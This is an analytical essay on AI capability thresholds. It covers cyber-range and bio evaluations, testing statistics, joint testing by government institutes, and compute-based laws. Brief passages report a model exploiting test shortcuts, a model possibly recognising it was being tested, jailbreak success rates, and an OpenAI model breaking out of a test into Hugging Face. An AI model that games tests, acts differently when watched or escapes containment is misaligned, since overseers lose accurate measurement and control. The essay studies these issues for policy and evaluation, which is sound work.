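| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 10 | 22 | 3 (later version: 6) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 10 | 22 | 2 (later report: 3) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 10 | 17 | 1 |

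Anterola and colleagues use AISI's newer figure for Mythos Preview and its older one for GPT-5.5, but both models cross the floor with either figure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 completions in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested after its first report. The same post reports 3 completions for GPT-5.5, but AISI had earlier found 2, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

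Kimi K3 is the most awkward case for the floor. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of the model three days after the date on the harmonization paper, and updated the assessment in August. On average the model got only about halfway through the attack, but it completed it once. Under the proposed rule, that single completion would have required stronger safeguards. The model's existing safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the weights.

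By then the best closed models were finishing the range in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts and averaging 28.5 steps. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to victory planted by its designers. Completing it therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside. AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

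Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Zero Energy took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. This evidence is also limited. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

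The lowest floor therefore no longer distinguishes between the leading models. It still works as a minimum, because weaker and more widely available models are only now reaching it. Zero Energy would be a natural test for one of the higher floors, but a pass-or-fail rule would have given no warning, because OpenAI's models went from never solving it to always solving it. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed rose from 11 to 16 to 22 as models approached finishing it for the first time. Anyone who publishes pass-or-fail results should also publish the average number of steps completed.

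### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds. If it completes the range twice, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 3% to 56%. If it never completes the range, the interval still reaches 31%.

Anterola and colleagues list several models with no completions as having a success rate below 5%, but the data don't support that. A tester would need 72 failures in a row before the upper end of the interval fell below 5%. They count 15 failures at the full budget for Claude Opus 4.5, but in April AISI had run only five of that model's attempts to the full budget. Five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 52%.

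Small samples also make it hard to compare models. The older version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of ten attempts and the newer version in 6. But a single model with a 45% success rate would show a gap of three or more between two batches of ten about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed a second range, which the older one could not, and this is better evidence that it was stronger.

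To stop the floor from depending on one noisy result, Anterola and colleagues add the rule that a model crosses it only if the lower end of the model's confidence interval is above zero. This adds nothing to a requirement of at least one success. A model with a true success rate of zero could never complete the range, so a single completion always rules zero out. For one completion in ten attempts, the lower end is 1 − 0.975^(1/10), or about 0.25%, and even one completion in a thousand gives a lower end above zero.

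One completion proves that a model can do the task, as long as the test worked properly, but the model may succeed only rarely. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has about a 10% chance of completing the range at least once in ten attempts, so whether it crosses the floor depends mostly on luck.

This also means that two honest testers can disagree. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10%, and two institutes each make ten attempts with identical setups. Each institute has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no completions and a 65% chance of seeing at least one. They reach different conclusions if only one sees a completion, which happens about 45% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65). With 30 attempts each, the chance of seeing no completions falls to about 4%, and they disagree only about 8% of the time.

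More attempts don't always help, as the chance of disagreement at other success rates shows:

| True success rate | 10 attempts each | 30 attempts each | 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30% | 50% | 23% |
| 10% | 45% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

If a model succeeds 2% of the time, two testers are more likely to disagree when each makes 30 attempts than when each makes 10. With 10 attempts, both usually miss the ability and so agree on the wrong answer. With 30, each has a roughly even chance of finding it. The number of attempts is therefore part of the threshold, like the token budget. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix this number in advance but don't propose one.

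A better rule would specify a success rate that matters. For example, a model could cross the floor when the lower end of its interval is above 1%. With ten attempts, a model would need two completions, so GPT-5.5 would cross and Kimi K3 would not. A model with a 1% success rate would cross by luck only 0.4% of the time. But ten attempts would miss a model with a 10% success rate about 74% of the time, so this rule needs a larger sample.

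Testers could also report each result as crossed, not crossed or undecided. "Not crossed" might require the upper end of the range to be below 5%, which would take at least 72 attempts. At $85 each, these would cost about $6,100 in model usage. That is little for a government or a developer, though newer models can cost several times as much per run. The result for Kimi K3 would be undecided until somebody ran more attempts.

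AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running an evaluation until the result is precise or stable enough. This could save money, but the stopping rule has to suit the threshold. If a tester keeps testing until a model first succeeds, every model with any chance of success will eventually cross the threshold.

The statistics matter mainly for models close to the floor, where the public most needs to know whether a crossing is real. GPT-6.2 Astra is far above the floor; it solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, which puts its success rate under those conditions at 74% or more.

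### Why there is no number for biological weapons

Biological weapons look like the easiest area for a common threshold, because companies already use similar words. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reviewed the frameworks of the forum's members and found slight variations on the idea that a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. But the forum had not agreed on what "significantly" meant or which baseline to use. It said a single evaluation was unlikely to be enough to show that a model had crossed the threshold, but it could not say which combination of test results would be.

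Anterola and colleagues also apply their formula to biological attacks, with casualties in place of dollars, but they have far less data. Researchers can use records of cyberattacks to correct a bad estimate of N, P or h. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the modern record gives almost no information about any of the three. Experts can provide estimates, and careful questioning can improve them, but there are almost no attacks to check them against.

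The success probability is especially hard to estimate because an attacker has to get through several stages. Some stages depend mainly on information, which is where language models help most. Others depend on materials, equipment and practical skill. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through the information stages and a 1% chance of getting through the practical ones. The overall chance is then 0.2%. A model that removes every information problem raises this to 1%, which is five times higher but still limited by the practical stages.

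That limit may offer less protection than it seems. If an attacker has two independent ways around an obstacle, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Laboratory automation and AI design tools could also turn practical problems into ones a computer can solve. Anterola and colleagues think the practical barriers still hold but are weakening.

Existing tests mostly measure the parts of the process that matter least for this question. Models have reached the top of some tests of biological knowledge. On a harder test of practical virology, the best model scored about 52%, against about 22% for human experts. Anthropic comes closest to testing the whole process, in trials that compare the plans people write with and without its models. Scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning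 level of 2. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful.

That drop is hard to interpret because the trials were small, the published figures have no confidence intervals, and the newer model may have recognised that it was being tested. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the trials. Anthropic wrote of its lower biological threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold".

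Anterola and colleagues describe what a future floor would need. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would simulate many combinations of their estimates. The floor would apply if, for example, the attacker's chance of success more than doubled in at least a tenth of the simulations. Only gains at the practical bottlenecks would count, because a model that improves the information stages alone may change the overall risk very little.

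Leaving out the number was right because a precise figure would make an average of expert guesses look like a measurement of the risk. The public can still learn which stages a company has tested and how its model performed on them.

### The pace of progress as a test for automated AI research

Automated AI research has no typical attack or victim from which to calculate expected harm, so Anterola and colleagues instead look for a minimum that the companies' existing thresholds already imply. They propose that a model crosses this minimum if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

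The number five comes from OpenAI, whose highest threshold refers to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold refers to progress at double speed over a year. The two require the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three. A year at double speed produces (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra year of progress, and three months at five times the normal speed produce (5 − 1) × ¼ = 1 extra year. Google DeepMind's wording, "substantially accelerating", is loose enough to fit both.

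One test measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It takes the difference in score between a company's new model and one released at least three months earlier, divides it by the time between the releases, and compares the result with the company's past rate of progress.

The test was tried on Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when Anthropic released it 134 days earlier, so the gain was 16 points, or about 43.6 points a year. Anthropic's earlier rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, well below the floor of 5. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross that floor.

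Outsiders can do this calculation with published scores, which is a great advantage over Anthropic's own threshold. But the inputs are rough. The past rate is based on two models, Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a chart, and Anthropic calculates the index from a different set of benchmarks than Epoch AI does.

The floor also misses slower but longer accelerations. A company that ran at three times its normal speed for a year would gain two extra years of progress, twice what either OpenAI's or Anthropic's wording requires under this interpretation, but it would never reach the floor of five times the trend. A rule based on extra progress would avoid this problem. On the figures above, Mythos Preview had gained about seven months on the trend in little more than four months, so it was over halfway to one extra year.

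Timing is another weakness. The test measures progress made before the new model could contribute to research, so any acceleration the model causes will show up only in its successors. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower, and outsiders would need access to unreleased models to notice.

The formula doesn't show whether AI caused the acceleration, because more computing power or staff could produce the same scores. Anterola and colleagues suggest looking at those inputs too, but they would keep the floor even if the cause were unclear, because faster progress from any source leaves less time to prepare for the other risks. That's a reasonable argument for stronger safeguards. But a company that crosses the floor should announce that progress has sped up, and claim that its models are automating research only if it has separate evidence.

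## Do different testers get the same result?

Even with identical setups, two testers can disagree by chance about a model that rarely succeeds. In practice their setups also differ, often in ways neither has noticed. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from three joint exercises by an international network of government testing bodies. In the first, three institutes' scores on one test agreed only after they compared their code and records. All three exercises used simpler tests than those developers use to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

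### The international network

The network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In their *Mission Statement*, the members planned to work towards common best practices for testing advanced AI, partly by testing models together.

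They have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and refocused it on how to evaluate models well, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The UK is coordinating it in 2026. Governments take part for different reasons. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, lists promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among the American aims in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Working together on methods doesn't commit any member to accept another's results.

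### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a freely downloadable model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores on two public tests:

| Institute | School maths problems (% correct) | Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) |
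|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but their scores were 6.5 points apart. The teams then shared their code and read the model's responses together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write while reasoning. Correcting these raised Singapore's score to 96.2.

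The reading test includes questions with no answer, to see whether the model invents one. The teams deliberately wrote different instructions for this test. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions, while the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving the prompt. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one, though each institute's stated margin of error was under half a point. Those margins did not include the effect of the prompt, so a reader who relied on them might have concluded that the institutes had tested different models.

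If a threshold had been set at 80, only the US would have reported that the model crossed it. That report would have been correct, because the model could score above 80 when prompted well.

### Machine graders and human graders

In early 2025, the network tested whether models' safeguards work in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards).

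Singapore's institute tested two AI models in every language. Human graders at the participating institutes then judged whether each response was acceptable, and a third AI model graded the same responses. On average, the human graders accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's.

The AI grader was often too lenient. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people rejected 81 of a model's responses and the AI grader rejected only 41, so it rated 90% acceptable compared with 80% for people. For the other model, the grader missed 19 of 30 unacceptable responses. The most common reason for disagreement across languages was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

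Human graders also disagree with one another. When a model's English and non-English responses received different verdicts, the responses themselves differed in more than 80% of cases. In the rest, the graders judged similar responses differently. For example, the model listed similar ways to disable copyright protection in French and English, but only the French grader thought they were detailed enough to act on. Local law also affects grading. A prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was supposed to test respect for copyright, but Canada's graders pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright there since 2016.

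Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests to see whether a slightly different computing environment would change the results. In Japan's run, one model resisted only about 36% of jailbreak attempts in Japanese, while the worse-performing model in Singapore's run resisted roughly 50%. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the computing environment, because people graded Singapore's run and an AI model graded Japan's.

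The network published its third exercise in July 2025. It tested agents, which are models that plan, use tools and act over many steps. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on hacking. Singapore led the first strand, which gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others were innocent but either contained a hidden malicious instruction or were easy to handle unsafely. France and Kenya contributed tasks, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English grading.

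The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it could not complete some of the innocent tasks for technical reasons. In English, around 30% of attempts at innocent tasks failed this way. The larger model therefore did not necessarily behave dangerously in the 54% of tasks it didn't pass.

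AI graders had more trouble judging agents than chat responses. One grader disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%, depending on the language. The AI graders classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. They also passed some agents that started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, though people counted this as partial compliance.

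### How the setup moves a score

The UK led the hacking strand. The British, Australian and EU testers ran two downloadable models on 40 puzzles from a test called Cybench and 79 from an easier one called Intercode. They began with ten attempts per puzzle and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

The choice of test had the largest effect. In one comparison, the better model solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and 10.5% of the Cybench ones. Changing the instructions had no significant effect, unlike in the 2024 reading test.

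Doubling the token budget to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, even though the better model had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. It was mostly repeating itself without making progress, and in 29% of its attempts it took exactly the same action at least three times in a row. The newer models on AISI's cyber range, by contrast, kept improving up to 100 million tokens. A token limit that is generous for one generation of models may therefore be too low for the next.

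Running more attempts per puzzle reduced uncertainty up to about five attempts and did little after that. The rule for counting successes matters a great deal. On about half of the Intercode puzzles (49% for one model and 57% for the other), the model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A model that solves a puzzle 30% of the time scores 30% if testers average its attempts, but almost always gets full credit if they require only one success in ten attempts.

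Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. That model's average score on Intercode fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. The other model was probably more stable because its default settings excluded unlikely words. Seah and colleagues mix up the two models in their list of key findings, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the mistake.

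Some of the puzzles had errors, so a low score can be the tester's fault. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a file from the internet that the test computer could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. It is unclear how many of those failures the problems caused, since a stronger model might have found another way to solve the puzzles.

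ARC-AGI-3 shows how far a setup can move a score. It is a set of puzzle games without instructions, not a safety test, but safety tests have the same problem. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). The model did so only with a special setup, as Faisal points out in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's November results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

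ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups and reports that GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, scored 62.7% on the standard one and 99.9% on the adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for it. The best run cost about $19,000 on the adapted setup, compared with $26,000 on the standard one. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added 7.6 points on the standard setup, while switching GPT-6.2 Astra to the adapted setup added almost 30.

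ARC Prize now reports both results because the standard setup is better for comparing companies' models, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the tools its developer provides. For a capability threshold, the higher score should normally count, provided the successes are genuine.

Mixing the two kinds of result is misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI compared its model's score of 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but did not use the official test environment. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, considered different settings acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

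### Results in languages other than English

Only the American institute ran the 2024 exercise's third test, which covered fourteen languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave the model worked examples in English whatever the language of the question, which may have caused part of the gap.

Vij and colleagues found that safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks. In Japan's run, 63.7% of jailbreak attempts against one model succeeded in Japanese, compared with 26.3% in English. But on privacy, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

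An average can hide such differences. Across all tasks, the models' scores in French and English differed by only about one point. Yet the models did 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks. A government that published only the average would tell French speakers that the safeguards worked about as well in French as in English, even though they worked less well against jailbreaks.

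Translation can also change what a test measures. In a Malay prompt, "forge" became a word that simply means "copy", which made a suspicious request look harmless. Models also often replied in English. One did so for more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, so its results partly measured its safeguards in English.

In the agent exercise, agents did slightly better in English overall, but this came from the larger model. The smaller one did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on tasks involving sensitive information. Canada's team looked into this and concluded that in Farsi the agents were worse at using the tools they needed to follow harmful instructions, not more cautious. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, so a reassuring result in Farsi may not hold for the next model.

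These findings are good reasons not to assume that an English result applies everywhere. They are much less useful for estimating the size of the gap in a current frontier model, because the samples were small and the main results came from a single run in each language. No institute can test every language alone. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, from the Singaporean regulator IMDA, argues that testers need a consistent method if they are to "rely on each other's results".

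### From joint exercises to thresholds

The network did not design any of these exercises to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The agent exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The main tests in all three exercises covered at most seven models, and the later two reports did not link scores to named models. People could learn from these exercises how testing goes wrong, but not whether a particular product was dangerous.

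The tasks were also far from the hardest cases. Llama scored close to the maximum on the maths test, and the hacking puzzles were much narrower than a simulated attack on a company network. No exercise measured whether a model helps people make biological weapons, the area where developers' threshold wordings are hardest to apply.

Conditions were unusually good for reaching agreement. Most of the models were freely downloadable, the tests were largely public, and the institutes wanted to find out why their results differed. Testers need the developer's permission to examine a closed frontier model, and a developer that disputes a result may refuse to share its records. Two institutes may also choose different tests. When the American and British institutes both examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and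 UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). Dividing the work this way covers more risks but doesn't check either institute's scores.

The exercises therefore show roughly how far apart honest results can be, but not how often testers would disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. That depends on how close the model is to the threshold. Two testers whose scores differ by nine points would disagree only if the threshold lay between their scores.

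### What evaluators should fix and report

By 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had turned some of these lessons into guidance for outside evaluators. It completed its first such document around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* covers automated tests of language models, mostly capability tests that somebody else has already built.

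Its main rule is that evaluators comparing models should always score them the same way. Whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose. Keeping them the same makes sense for testing whether a prompt suits one model better than another. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should adapt the prompt to the model, because results from a poor prompt are weak evidence of its ability.

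To stop this tuning from inflating the result, the network recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. Evaluators first look at a handful of questions, then adjust their prompts on 70–80% of the total and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final scoring. These percentages are a starting point, since a very large test would need a smaller share for tuning.

Evaluators should record all of the model's inputs and outputs, the model version, the company serving it, the code and the settings. Reports should state how uncertain the result is and whether safeguards were on. If an AI model does the grading, people should check a representative sample of its grades. These rules would have made the errors in the 2024 maths test much easier to find.

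The network suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This can expose a faulty setup, but an evaluator who looks for errors only when the scores disagree will tend to end up with the developer's score. The network also recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their methods before they start, which offers some protection against this bias.

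OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), from May, takes a similar approach but concentrates on agents. It matches the setup to the claim that the evaluator wants to support:

| Claim | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| A model can do a certain kind of task | The strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget a capable user would have |
| One model is better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared setup or a fixed set of setups chosen in advance |
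| Safeguards can withstand an attack | The strongest credible attack for the type of attacker in question |

Evaluators should report the number of attempts, the token budget and the cost. OpenAI also wants them to consider the expected cost of each success, since a low success rate may still be dangerous if attackers can afford to keep trying. If scores are still rising when the budget runs out, evaluators should report the result as a lower bound.

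The playbook adds checks for results that look valid but aren't. METR, for instance, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Reviewers found that some of its successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded those successes. This is an exception to counting the highest score, because a setup that lets a model cheat may overstate what it can do.

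OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on how to get the best performance. This advice is fairly credible for capability thresholds, because OpenAI may have to add safeguards if its models score higher. But the same advice could favour OpenAI's models in comparisons with rivals, so a neutral body should choose the setup for those comparisons.

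The network based its document mainly on the US draft guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from which it takes three principles: results should be comparable, tests should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. It adds more specific advice for outside evaluators, particularly on elicitation, which is called "performance optimisation" in the US draft. Because one document draws on the other, the two are not independent evidence that experts have converged on the same rules. OpenAI's agreement that a test's purpose should determine its setup is stronger evidence, although its playbook has no equivalent of the separate question sets and nothing on languages.

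None of this settles how to test a model against a safety threshold. The network's document leaves out the interpretation of results, safeguard testing, and trials of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. It leaves most of the detail on agents to other publications, including the US draft. These are the main methods used for the cyber and biological thresholds, so two institutes could follow the document closely and still test in different ways whether a model has crossed one.

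The network also hasn't settled which checks matter most when money is short, or whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough. France's institute suggests that evaluators first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. A testing body that followed this advice would spend most of its effort on models near a threshold.

Members haven't settled how much to publish either. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous material such as test questions on biological weapons. The network plans to work on more best practices, especially for agents.

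## What do official thresholds tell the public today?

The institutes in these exercises had no official threshold to compare their scores with. The EU, California and New York do have official thresholds, each based on the amount of computation used in training, and they also require large developers to publish capability thresholds of their own. The US federal government instead has a cyber test whose tasks and pass mark are secret.

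### Thresholds that count computation

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's figure.

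| Law | Training computation | Further condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None, but the developer can contest the classification | Notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents |
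| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |

Applying these thresholds doesn't require testing a model. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts during training) for each token of training text. Llama 3.1 405B, the model that three institutes tested together in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well below California's.

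Outsiders can also do this calculation if they know the two inputs, though many companies no longer publish them. The count is precise and easy to audit, but it is a flawed measure of danger in at least three ways.

Training keeps getting more efficient. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the EU's threshold. Yet DeepSeek built R1 on it, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several maths and coding tests. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. Within three years, then, a developer could reproduce today's frontier without crossing any of the three thresholds. Legislators could lower the thresholds, but they would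 then cover more harmless models. Llama 3.1 405B, which is weak by current standards, already exceeds the EU's threshold for "systemic risk".

The count also leaves out the computation used to run a model. On the UK institute's simulated network attack, models got further when allowed more tokens, but their training computation, and therefore their legal status, did not change.

Derived models are the third problem. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training computation. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Retraining a downloadable model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that. A developer can also distil a large model, by training a smaller one on its answers, and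 get much of its ability with much less computation. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, but as computation prices fall, more of these models will cost less than that.

The EU handles these cases better than the US states do because it treats the count as a presumption. The Commission can classify a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk based on other evidence, such as benchmark results or the number of business users, and the developer of a model above that threshold can argue against the classification. Koessler and colleagues similarly proposed using compute thresholds as a first filter.

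The AI Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list helps the public see which developers have extra duties, but readers could easily misread it. "Systemic risk" sounds like the finding of an investigation, when a model may be listed only because of its estimated training compute.

### Laws that hold developers to their own words

SB 53's second threshold describes harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its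 developer or user.

Koessler and colleagues' template for a risk threshold needed an amount of damage and a probability, but California's statute gives only the damage. One model might have a 1 in 10 chance of contributing to such an incident and another a 1 in 100,000 chance. The statute has only the word "material" to separate them, with no numerical cutoff.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that explains how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. It must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of what outside evaluators contributed. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services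 summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish these documents, breaks its own framework, doesn't report a critical incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but neither state can fine a company for choosing a lax threshold.

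This gives developers an incentive to be vague. A company breaks the law if its framework commits it to pausing a release when a model reaches some level of ability and it carries on regardless, but not if the framework says only that it "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that most frameworks already used such phrases for major steps, so the easiest way to comply was to leave them in. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company that the full rules cover.

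Still, the law has given the public more reason to believe a developer's statement that a model is below its threshold. Before 2026, a developer that published a misleading safety claim risked little more than embarrassment. Now it risks a lawsuit, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. This gain is limited, because the ban on false statements exempts those made in good faith. OpenAI appears to have made an honest mistake when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a second tester would mainly catch mistakes of that kind.

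The EU is stricter on paper. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. SB 53 doesn't require comparable precision.

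Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the release. The signatory normally has to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or it can't find anyone qualified. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, and since August 2026 it has had the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

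Most of this reaches officials, not the public. Signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A European citizen might learn that a company placed its model in a certain tier, but would depend on the AI Office to check whether a second team would have placed it there and to disclose the result.

### Carnegie's verdict on California

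*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment and published on 10 November, is the most thorough look so far at how to put SB 53 into practice. It describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies powers to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

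The report treats SB 53 as a critical first step but finds that California still needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment, a way to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and a way to address the possibility that AI fully automates AI research. Some basic choices are still open, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

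SB 53 counts loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July, so that provision wouldn't cover it. Another part of the definition covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and a lawyer might argue that it applies here. But a state would want to know when an AI system breaks out of a test and into another company's computers, and the duty to report it shouldn't depend on a creative legal argument.

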